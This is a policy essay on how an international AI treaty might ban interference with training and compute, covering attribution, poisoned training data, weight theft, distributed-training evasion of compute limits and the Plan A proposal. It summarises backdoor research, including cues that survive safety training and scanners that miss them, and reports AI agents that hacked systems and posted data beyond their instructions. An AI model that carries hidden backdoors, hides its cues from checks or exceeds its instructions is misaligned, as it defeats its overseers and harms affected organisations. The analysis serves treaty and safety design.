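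Seeking too much certainty can have a similar effect. Suppose the defender has evidence that B is 80 per cent likely to be guilty, and would retaliate on that evidence, but decides to investigate further. In half the cases, the investigation raises the probability to 95 per cent, and in the other half it lowers it to 65 per cent. The defender now retaliates only in the first half, so a guilty B escapes in about four out of ten cases in which it would previously have been punished. The defender punishes fewer innocent states, which is a benefit, but B has less to fear from retaliation if it interferes.

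Baliga and colleagues found that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will respond. A treaty is one way to do this. But the defender shouldn't commit to retaliating more after every signal, because a state that expects punishment even when it behaves well has less to lose by attacking.

Under a ban on interference, money spent on telling attackers apart may therefore be worth more than money spent on catching more attacks. The model leaves out allies, courts and public opinion, all of which could make a government want more proof than the model's defender does. It also doesn't apply in the same way to MAIM, which doesn't depend on attribution. A state that breaks a treaty's ban escapes any penalty unless the victim can identify it.

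### Intrusions by AI agents

If AI agents make break-ins easier, attribution will become harder. Investigators have often argued that only a few governments are capable of a sophisticated intrusion, and a model that could do the work of a skilled team of hackers would weaken that argument. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted some internal work on a new model in August 2026 because of the cyber threat the model might pose.

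When more actors can carry out an attack, there are more suspects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evidence from an attack would appear 80 per cent of the time if State B did it and 10 per cent of the time if any one other suspect did. With one other equally likely suspect, the probability that B did it is 89 per cent. With ten others, it falls to 44 per cent, although the evidence is the same. Attackers who use the same AI model may also leave similar code behind, which would raise the 10 per cent figure.

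If attackers use a model that runs on a company's servers, the company may have a record of every instruction they gave it, which could serve as evidence. A treaty could require AI companies to preserve such records. But this would do little against a government that ran its own model or a freely available one.

AI agents can also break into systems when nobody has told them to. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an incident that led to the summer pause. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up a test wrongly, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Condon reported that in September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American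 financial markets, the agents found freely available information and posted it elsewhere online.

If an American company's agent broke into a listed Chinese training site without orders, the United States would not be in breach of the sample first-step clause, because the agent wasn't acting on the American government's instructions. China would see a capable American model inside its most sensitive computers, be told it was an accident, and have no easy way to check. A government that had planned the intrusion and arranged for a friendly company to carry it out could give the same excuse.

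The answer should probably be different if an intelligence agency was running the agent. States are generally responsible for their officials' actions even when the officials exceed their orders, and it would be odd to treat an agency's software more leniently. A treaty could explicitly make each party responsible for any AI agent that its agencies operate.

A duty to report accidents would help with private companies, but a company may not know what its agents have done. OpenAI was still reviewing the summer's incidents on government websites when it disclosed them in late September. The 24-hour notice rule suggested earlier would be useless if the 24 hours began only when the company happened to discover an incident. Parties would therefore also have to require companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

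Attribution can be uncertain even among friendly parties. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. According to Condon, OpenAI had not confirmed this. The department, Transluce and OpenAI were all in the same country and had no obvious reason to escalate the incident.

### What each trigger requires an accuser to prove

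| Trigger | What somebody has to prove | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| First-step, in a ban | A listed act took place at a listed site, and a particular state was responsible | Mostly with the victim, except for the attacker's orders |
| Effects-based, in a ban | The specified loss occurred, a hostile act caused it, and a particular state was responsible | The same, plus maintenance and failure records |
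| Threat-based, in an exception | The project exists, is doing or about to do what the treaty describes, and is dangerous enough | Mostly with the target |
| Discretionary, in an exception | The named state or body made the decision | In a letter or a record of votes |

The more facts investigators have to establish, the less sure they can be that all of them are true. If they are 90 per cent sure of each of two independent facts, they can be 81 per cent sure of both. With three facts this falls to 73 per cent, and with four to 66 per cent.

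First-step triggers have another advantage over effects-based ones in detection, though attribution is equally hard under both. An effects-based trigger usually makes an investigator start from a hardware fault, unless the damage was obviously caused by an attack, such as a missile strike. Nearly all hardware faults have innocent causes, so any given fault is very unlikely to be sabotage. An unknown account running code on a listed training server is much rarer and more suspicious. If one in five such events were the work of a foreign agency, an alert from the same test as before would be right 96 per cent of the time.

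A threat-based exception mostly avoids the question of who attacked, but it can still be hard to tell who is responsible for the threat. A company from one country may rent chips in a second from an owner in a third, so an accuser may know where a suspicious run is taking place but not whose it is. The accuser must also prove that the run poses a future threat, which no log can show. Compute limits can replace part of this proof, but measuring compute requires inspectors or monitoring equipment.

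A discretionary trigger requires the least proof, since a letter announcing the decision is enough. But a government that acts on that decision alone will still have to persuade its allies, and the state it attacked, that it wasn't responding to one of the 48 false alarms.

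## Harm that exists before anyone can see it

Investigators can only weigh evidence that someone has noticed, such as a stalled training run or an unknown account on a server. Some interference shows no signs for years, although the damage or exposure already exists. In AI development, this latent harm takes three main forms.

| Form | When the harm begins | First visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | When a model learns from the data, often months after someone planted it | Someone activates the hidden behaviour or a scan finds it, perhaps years later |
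| Stolen model weights | When the thief finishes copying, within hours or days | Old logs, a defector or a suspiciously similar rival model, perhaps never |
| Intruders who wait | Exposure begins on entry, damage only if they act | The owner finds the intruder or a system suddenly fails, perhaps years after entry |

### Poisoned training data

An attacker poisons a model by corrupting its training data. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, such as a rare phrase. (Researchers call this cue a trigger, which is unrelated to a treaty's trigger.) Without the cue the model works normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

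Suppose someone plants false material on public websites in January 2027. A developer collects it in June and trains a model on it in September and October. The model is corrupted from then on, but if the attacker waits until December 2029 to use the cue that triggers the corrupted behavior, the developer has no sign of it for more than two years. Under an effects-based ban, the developer would have no grounds for complaint until that December.

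Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether an outsider could get corrupted material into real datasets. They studied ten image datasets that developers download from the web. For $60, they could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two datasets, or about 40,000 of the 400 million images in the smaller one. Many earlier poisoning experiments had succeeded with that share or less. The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset this large. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now have a check that shows whether a file has changed since it was catalogued. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized pictures.

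Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was harmless and only made the model produce gibberish after a cue. It failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

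This removes an apparent natural defence. If attackers had to corrupt a fixed share of the data, they would need more poisoned data for larger models, and the volume might expose them.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that developers give a model before release, partly to make it safe. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, had already shown that some backdoors do survive it. They deliberately built models with hidden behaviours, including one that wrote sound code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove such behaviours. One method, adversarial training, tries to provoke bad behaviour and correct it, but it can instead teach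 a model to hide its cue, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai.

Poisoned web pages would enter a model during its initial training, but the Anthropic researchers had not planted the behaviour at that stage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did plant backdoors during initial training, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. They found that a backdoor could survive later training on clean data and go undetected in capability tests. Developers also filter the data they collect, so planted text may never reach the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a way to estimate how much gets through and concluded that poisoning through public websites is feasible. These experiments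 used models much smaller than the leading ones.

Detection improved in 2026 but probably isn't good enough to support one state's accusation against another. Microsoft built a scanner that relies partly on backdoored models' tendency to reproduce fragments of the data that corrupted them. Microsoft reported few false positives on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the scanner works best when the cue that activates a backdoor always produces the same output. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorised fragments.

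Their alternative is to train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ internally. Across eight backdoors, prompts related to the hidden behaviour ranked well above chance. But the researchers had specified a few of the related topics by hand, so an auditor who knew nothing about the cue might do worse.

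A treaty body would also have to scan models that companies had trained in unfamiliar ways. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models because one training setting was different. The researchers removed both errors with a correction, but they already knew which models were clean, which an inspector would not know.

All three methods need access to the model's weights. A victim can scan its own model, but inspectors can't repeat the scan unless the victim lets them use the weights, which are its most valuable secret. A positive result also doesn't show who planted the behaviour.

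### Stolen weights and waiting intruders

Stealing a model is quicker than poisoning one. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top openly released models take up about one terabyte. Copying that much over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. The thief can use the copy almost at once, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

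The owner may take much longer to find out. According to American prosecutors, a Google engineer began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and software in May 2022, and Google learned of it 19 months later, in December 2023. AI companies guard such secrets closely, although these files were not weights.

Discovery doesn't undo the harm either. A state that promised to delete stolen weights couldn't prove that it had kept no copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

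Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, is the best-known example of intruders who gain access long before they do damage. It broke into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In February 2024, American agencies said the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt their services in a crisis. China denies involvement. If a similar group were inside the network of an AI company's electricity supplier, it might be able to stop a training run at any time, but the AI company would lose nothing until it did.

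### Whether an access rule would help

Kurosaki argues that effects-based thresholds largely protect victims only after the harm becomes visible. Kurosaki accepts that a poisoned model is arguably impaired from the moment of poisoning, but points out that nobody can demonstrate the impairment until it appears. Theft fits these thresholds even less well, because nothing stops working. Kurosaki's answer is the access rule, which makes the unauthorised entry itself the breach.

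Kurosaki gives the example of a trial the UK hosted in April 2023, in which British, American and Australian drones shared data and retrained their AI models in flight. If an adversary had secretly copied or poisoned that data, the UK would have had no clear basis for calling the intrusion a violation of sovereignty, and therefore no clear basis for countermeasures. A plea of necessity wouldn't help much, because an imminent peril is hard to show when the harm hasn't appeared.

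This is a strong legal argument, but an access rule offers little practical protection until someone discovers the intrusion. Suppose an owner has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding an intruder who is still inside. Over five years, the chance of finding one who stays is about 95 per cent. An intruder who copies the weights and leaves within a month has only a 5 per cent chance of being found, unless the owner later finds traces in its logs. The rule should therefore deter groups that stay inside, like Volt Typhoon, much better than it deters thieves.

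It does improve the victim's position after the discovery, because the victim doesn't have to search for damage that may not exist or that no scanner can find.

The rule does much less against poisoning, because the $60 attack needs no entry to the developer's systems.

An access rule also treats harmless and grave intrusions alike. An agency that reads a data centre's maintenance rota commits the same breach as one that copies all of a model's weights. Severity still matters when the victim responds, because countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury. When harm is latent, nobody knows how large the injury is, and a victim that can't tell whether an intruder copied the weights may assume the worst.

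A treaty could reduce this problem by grading intrusions according to how far the intruder got. Entry to the office network might justify a demand for an explanation, while entry to the training servers might justify a suspension of chip sales. Entry to the servers that store the model weights would justify the strongest responses short of force. The parties could establish each kind of entry from reliable logs, without having to prove damage. But they would have to agree on where each part of the network begins, and companies often rearrange their networks.

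### What a compute limit can miss

The exception for forbidden projects has a similar problem, because a project can be dangerous before it crosses any limit that outsiders can measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP works only if dangerous projects are large.

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would fit under the limit in about two years at the slowest rate and in less than seven months at the fastest. A treaty that restricted research would slow this progress. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes that algorithms would then improve by only 50 per cent a year, which would extend the time to nearly six years.

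A developer can also make a model more capable by using more computation after training. "Reasoning" models, for example, work through a problem at length before answering. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit, and then use ten times as much computation running it on AI research, none of which would count toward a limit on training. Barnett notes, however, that dangerous amounts of such computation may need a large cluster, which the treaty would already monitor.

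Rahman, who works at MIRI, modelled a developer that has up to about two years to train an AI model across many small sites. Each site stays within the registration limit of 16 H100 chips in MIRI's draft agreement, and 100-megabit internet connections, like those of many homes, link the sites. The sites work separately for a while before combining their results, so they exchange far less data than chips in one building do.

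| Size of run | Sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model | 625 | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The larger figures are extrapolations, because the biggest published run that used this family of techniques took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the experiments behind Rahman's main assumptions involved at most 16 copies of a model. The conclusion in the first row is fairly safe, since that run is only about twice the size of a completed one. The totals also overstate how good the resulting models would be. Rahman estimates that a well-planned run in a single data centre could match the model from the 10^25 FLOP run with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

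MIRI's draft already covered such networks in principle, because its definition of a cluster includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together". MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that this is hard to enforce, since the owner of a small site could deny any prohibited activity. MIRI therefore proposed a second limit that an inspector could check by looking at the chips. A site would also need registration if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The old definition favoured chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Fifty older A100s, for instance, have 4,000 gigabytes but stay within the limit on computing power.

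In April 2026, MIRI said the new limit would nearly double an evader's costs. A month later, Rahman's paper put the increase at roughly 50 per cent for a 10^25 FLOP run, with about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality. Applying those figures to the table gives roughly 170 sites and $46 million, which might deter a company but is a small sum for a government. The new limit also doesn't prevent the cheapest breach, because each of the two sites in the first row contains exactly 16 H100s and so exceeds neither limit.

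MIRI thinks a secret network would be discovered anyway, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and one of them might talk. That is plausible for the largest runs, but a handful of people could maintain two sites, and perhaps even 34. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but not against states. None of the paper's six countermeasures gets a high rating against states, although Rahman thinks chip registers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would be much stronger in combination.

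Protective action would be difficult too. A state that found one site would have found 16 chips and an internet connection, which is hardly credible evidence of a superintelligence project. Destroying that site might not stop the run, because recent techniques tolerate the loss of some sites. The state might have to raid dozens of ordinary buildings at once, some in the middle of cities.

### Remedies and their cost in clarity

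A treaty's ban on interference could cover the steps that lead to hidden harm, such as installing dormant software in a rival's systems or planting false material for a rival's developers to collect. Installing dormant software is a fairly clear act, but a ban on planting false material would depend on intent, because governments publish false material for many reasons.

Article VIII of the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses forbidden projects by restricting research itself. It covers research into distributed training methods and ways to make AI development more efficient. A technical body classifies this research as "controlled" or "banned" and can revise the categories. Nobody may fund, teach or publish banned research.

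Such an article could stop some of the networks in Rahman's model from becoming practical, but its scope would be very unclear. Methods that keep a training run going when one site drops out can also help a single data centre cope with its constant hardware faults, so an engineer who improved them couldn't tell from the text whether the work was banned. A breach of a research ban should therefore probably lead to an inspection and never to an attack.

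Stored evidence would help with harm that today's tests can't find. Developers already save checkpoints, and a treaty could require them to keep some for ten years. Keeping a one-terabyte checkpoint from each day of a 60-day run would take 60 terabytes of storage, which costs very little compared with the run. A better scanner in 2030 could examine a model from 2027. Comparing the checkpoints might show when a backdoor appeared, and so which part of the training data to investigate, if the developer had kept the data too. Each stored checkpoint is another copy that someone could steal, so the treaty body should hold only a cryptographic commitment to it. The standard would be less clear because no clean result would be final, and a model that passed every test on release could become evidence of a breach years later.

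Late discoveries also require a rule about when a claim expires. Suppose a thief copies a state's model weights in March 2027 and the state finds out in June 2029. A two-year limit that ran from the theft would have expired three months earlier, but one that ran from discovery would last until June 2031. American trade secrets law gives an owner three years to sue from when the owner discovered the theft, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

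What counts as discovery is unclear. An owner might dismiss an odd alert in 2027, confirm an intrusion in 2028 and identify the state behind it in 2029, and the owner would hold all the records of these events. A treaty could count the time limit for claims from the day the victim notifies the technical body, and require that notice within 30 days of confirming an intrusion. Governments would probably also want an outer limit of perhaps ten years, so that they didn't have to answer indefinitely for their predecessors' actions.

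Compute limits need regular revision as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel could adjust the limit when a new model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before. The paper notes that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update the Act's thresholds without Parliament's full approval.

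A formula would keep the revised limit fairly clear. If the computation needed to pass a standard set of tests fell to a third, so would the limit, from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A panel using its own judgement could respond to an unexpected kind of AI, but governments would lobby it whenever a revision helped or hurt their own companies. Under either system, a developer planning next year's training run couldn't be sure it would be lawful, and each reduction would bring more harmless models under the ban. Revision also can't help indefinitely. Barnett writes that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

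A residual clause covers acts that the drafters didn't think of. MIRI's phrase about chips "networked to perform workloads together" worked much like one, and it gave inspectors nothing to measure.

A residual clause might therefore work best as a stopgap with mild consequences. It could entitle a state to an explanation and an inspection while a joint commission decided whether to add the act to the list. The addition should apply only to later acts, so that governments know in advance what is banned. But the first state to exploit a gap would face little more than an inspection, even if it had used the gap to steal a model.

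## The same incidents under each kind of clause

Suppose that State A and State B have joined a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, and requires parties to declare runs above 10^22. Four invented incidents follow:

1. During a border clash, A's drone hits a listed data centre in B that holds hospital records, army intelligence files and a training run. A says it was aiming at the army's servers.
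2. B's engineers find an unknown administrator account that has been inside a listed cluster for 14 weeks. They find no damage, and an early trace leads to a server in A.
3. B finishes training a model in January. In September a new scanner finds a backdoor that nobody has used yet. The poisoned text came from public websites that a company in A had bought.
4. A's spies discover 20,000 chips running in a disused mine in B. A calculates that in two days they have done about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so it sends in code that stops the run and erases the checkpoints. In fact only a third of the chips were training the model, and the run had reached about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

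The result depends on which of three versions of the treaty the two states signed:

- The first-step version uses the earlier sample clause. Striking, entering or altering a listed site without consent is a breach, and unlisted sites have no protection.
- Under the threat-based version, an act is a breach if it seriously endangers another party's AI training or hardware. A party may act against a project on credible evidence of imminent danger.
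- The discretionary version has a council of 15 states. A simple majority decides whether an act was a breach and whether a party may act against a project.

| Incident | Clause | Is there a breach? | When can anyone know? | What must somebody prove? | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strike | First-step | Yes | Within days | The site was on the list and the drone was A's | Condemning a lawful attack on military servers |
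| | Threat-based | Probably | Once B shows what the chips were doing | The strike seriously endangered AI work | Clearing A because B keeps its training secret |
| | Discretionary | If eight members say so | At the vote | Nothing fixed | Members vote with their allies |
| Intruder | First-step | Yes, if A was responsible | When investigators identify the state, perhaps after years | Entry without consent, and A's responsibility | Blaming the wrong state |
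| | Threat-based | Unclear | Later still, if ever | Also what the intruder could do or meant to do | Mistaking a spy for a saboteur |
| | Discretionary | If eight members say so | At the vote | Nothing fixed | Excusing A because other members spy too |
| Backdoor | First-step | No | Once the logs show that nobody entered | Nothing further | Missing real sabotage |
| | Threat-based | Yes, if A was responsible | September at the earliest | The backdoor is real, dangerous and A's work | Never finding out who planted it |
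| | Discretionary | If eight members say so | At a vote after September | Nothing fixed | Blaming the usual suspect |
| Sabotaged run | First-step | No | As soon as somebody checks the list | The mine wasn't on it | Leaving harmless projects open to attack |
| | Threat-based | Depends on A's evidence | After a review, if any evidence survives | The evidence was credible and the danger imminent | Excusing an attack on a run below the limit |
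| | Discretionary | Yes, unless the council had approved | Once investigators identify A | A acted without a vote | Punishing a state that had no time to ask |

### Where the clauses disagree

The three versions of the clause produce the most similar results for the drone strike, because nobody doubts that it happened. They differ mainly in how they treat A's excuse. A violates the first-step clause even if the law of war allowed it to hit the army's servers, while the threat-based clause requires B to reveal what it was training.

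Whether the intrusion is a breach depends largely on whether "endangers" refers to what the intruder could have done or what it intended to do. An administrator account could have halted the run at any moment, so if capability is enough, almost any serious intrusion is a breach and the clause works much like a first-step one. If intent is required, B has to prove that the intruder planned to interfere, even though the account did nothing. A would call the intrusion ordinary espionage, and some council members would probably accept that because their own agencies do the same.

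The first-step clause is weakest on the backdoor, because nobody entered a listed site. The threat-based clause covers it, but B still has to show that A's government was behind the company that bought the websites, and that company may no longer exist by September.

Whether A's sabotage of the run is a breach depends on the clause. A does not breach the first-step clause, because the mine wasn't listed, and the same would be true if A had wrecked a university's weather model. Other international law might still forbid the attack. A does breach the discretionary clause, because it didn't ask first. If A had asked, B might have heard about the request and moved the chips.

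The threat-based clause is the hardest to apply here. A was right that B had hidden a run, but overestimated its size by a factor of three. If the run had continued at the same speed, it would have passed the limit a little over two days later. A will say B was about to break the ban, and B will say it planned to stop at 5 × 10^23. The training schedule might have settled the question, but A's code may have erased it along with the checkpoints.

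### A test of written criteria on real incidents

There are no past cases for testing a ban on interference with AI training and compute, so the closest evidence comes from incident reporting. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten documented incidents.

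The criteria form a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within scope. The assessor then immediately escalates three kinds of incident, even without known harm: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control over a system. For the rest, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause, then considers the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders and whether it can be reversed. A last step covers near misses. The assessor ends by escalating the case, sending an alert or discarding the case. For each incident, the researchers asked which step would have flagged it and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed the facts to see when the outcome changed.

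Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to nothing. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. Users of the chatbot Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, and this led to escalation only because the assessors could count the images together.

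The researchers found similar weaknesses in existing law. They say the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred. SB 53 also applies its thresholds to each incident separately, and one of them is more than $1 billion in property damage. If a treaty copied this figure, a rival could destroy 33,000 of the $30,000 chips in the earlier example without meeting the threshold.

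Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because assessors can rarely establish it early. They note that under the World Health Organization's rules, states must report certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate. This supports a first-step trigger for the duty to report, but not necessarily for harsher measures.

The study provides fairly good evidence about the kinds of incident that written criteria miss, but little about how often they would miss them. It covered only ten incidents, and the researchers wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently. The severity step requires level 4 in at least one category of their written scale. Neither the Grok case nor a case of psychological harm from chatbots reached that level, but the results list both as escalated. The assessors therefore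 seem to have relied partly on their own judgement instead of the written threshold.

Treaty cases would be harder in two ways. A mistaken finding could lead to retaliation, whereas a mistaken escalation in an incident-reporting system wastes some officials' time. The study also discarded a case of military AI targeting because existing rules exclude military uses, and an AI treaty with the same exclusion would leave out many of the projects that rivals fear most.

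### A graduated clause

The three kinds of trigger could each govern the response they suit best. An invented clause might read:

> A Party that confirms unauthorised access to its listed site, or a planted backdoor in a model trained there, shall notify the technical body within 72 hours. Every Party shall then preserve its records and admit inspectors on request. If the technical body finds that another Party was responsible and that its act caused damage, the injured Party may take proportionate measures short of force until the responsible Party stops and repairs the damage. Copying model weights counts as damage. No Party shall use force against another Party's AI project unless two thirds of the Council, excluding the accuser and the accused, find it necessary, or unless a prohibited project poses an imminent danger and the Council cannot meet in time.

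An act or a hidden fault in a model can trigger an inspection, and nobody has to show who caused it. Countermeasures require proof of both damage and responsibility. The use of force requires either a collective judgement or a threat. The third paragraph can only restrict the use of force, since a treaty can't easily permit what the UN Charter forbids. B would keep its right to defend itself against an armed attack.

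After the drone strike, B could reach the second paragraph within days, because the damage is obvious. The intruder would lead only to an inspection, unless inspectors found that it had copied the weights. The backdoor would also lead to an inspection, which B could not have demanded under the plain first-step clause.

None of the three paragraphs restrains A at the mine, because the mine isn't a listed site and most governments wouldn't call erasing checkpoints a use of force. A fourth paragraph could allow sabotage short of force against an unlisted site only after its owner had refused inspectors for 24 hours. Inspectors at the mine would have found a run that was undeclared but still below the ban's threshold.

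The clauses still leave a good deal to judgement. The technical body has to decide how sure it must be about who was responsible, and whether an unused backdoor has caused damage. The injured state decides what is proportionate, at least at first. In an emergency, a single government decides whether the danger is imminent and whether the Council can meet.

A state could exploit the first paragraph by breaking in repeatedly without doing provable damage, since the only penalty would be another inspection. Gomez and colleagues point to an EU rule that makes financial firms add up related incidents with the same root cause. A treaty could similarly treat three confirmed intrusions by one state in a year as damage. The state might then limit itself to two a year, but that would still be an improvement.

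An attacker could also keep the second paragraph from applying by withholding its records, since the technical body might then never establish who was responsible. The treaty could let the injured party suspend chip sales to any state that refused to cooperate. An innocent state that had lost its records would also face suspension, but only until it let inspectors in.

The emergency exception is the most dangerous gap. A large cluster could pass the limit within hours, before 15 governments are likely to meet and vote. Almost any large secret run would therefore qualify as an emergency, and a state that wanted to attack could wait until it was too late to call a meeting. The drafters could limit emergency action to the reversible power cut suggested earlier and require a Council vote within three days.

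The notice rule could also overwhelm the technical body if sites reported every minor intrusion. For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues suggest reacting to an abnormal change in their rate, as banks do with fraud losses. A site could report a monthly count of minor intrusions and call for inspectors only when the count rose well above normal. But if a spy had been there from the start, the normal count would already include the spy's intrusions, so they wouldn't trigger an inspection.

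### Plan A and mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, takes almost the opposite approach. It describes in great detail how states would watch each other's computers and destroy them, but sets almost no rules for what should happen between those two steps. Its proposal, called Plan A, is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the post that launched the scenario on 9 July, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stressed that it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

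Under the deal, both countries declare their chips, publish their AI research and let each other monitor their large data centres. Each regulates its own companies. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both sides.

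In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said that if bargaining fails, a worried government can first use ordinary pressure, such as tariffs. As a last resort, it can destroy the data centres its rival has built since the deal began, knowing that the rival will probably do the same in return. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

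Kokotajlo recommends giving each country two ways to disable the other's new chips. The chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival's troops could easily reach them. If troops were sent, the operators would presumably wreck the chips before they arrived. Losing the new chips would leave each side with roughly the computing power it had before the deal, and Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at sites near Washington.

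Each government has sole discretion over the trigger. The treaty doesn't define how grave a danger must be to justify destruction, so the main restraint on a state is what it would lose by acting. Withholding a code wouldn't count as interference under the definition suggested earlier, because the owner had agreed to it. Sending troops into Mongolia, however, would need at least Mongolia's consent.

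### Why its authors worry about breakdown

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI system, and the next most likely is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the project's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. One of the plan's authors puts the risk from a secret project at around 20 per cent.

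The argument for this ranking is that a secret project would have very few chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips and calculates that a country hiding the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Arms control agreements often don't last that long. Alexander notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years.

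In *additional research for plan a*, the team says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about the estimate for them. But the concern about breakdown doesn't depend on that figure. Kokotajlo recalls that in roughly two of about ten role-playing exercises that began with a deal like Plan A, a new American administration lifted the limits and misaligned AI then took over. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates a failure that a trigger can't prevent by itself, because even when everyone can see what the new government is doing, the other states still have to decide whether to stop it.

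### Objections and replies

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the Plan A deal could make its own collapse more dangerous. The deal holds back software improvements but lets the world's stock of AI chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would be 25 times faster and take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take a day or less.

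The other side would have to detect the breach and destroy the chips within that time. Forethought doubts that it could, but is more worried that it wouldn't choose to. The fear of retaliation that stops a state from launching nuclear missiles would here stop it from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres too. To keep the rival from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, and it could expect to lose its own.

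As before, let *p* be the probability of danger and *M* the cost of leaving a dangerous project alone, and let *C* be the value of the compute that the punishing state would lose. It loses this even if its suspicion is correct, so destruction makes sense only when

*p* × *M* > *C*.

If *M* is 100 and *C* is 5, a 5 per cent probability of danger is enough. If the economy comes to depend on AI and *C* rises to 40, the probability has to exceed 40 per cent. The threat therefore weakens as the stock of chips grows, which is when a breach would be most dangerous.

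Kokotajlo replies that a government that acts should face serious consequences, because otherwise governments would wreck each other's compute over trade disputes. If other countries aren't frightened enough to act, the danger is probably lower, and everyone has still gained several years to study it. This answer is reasonable for a government that judges the risk correctly, but Kokotajlo's greatest fear is that regulators will misjudge it, and serious consequences for acting make it easier for them to persuade themselves that all is well.

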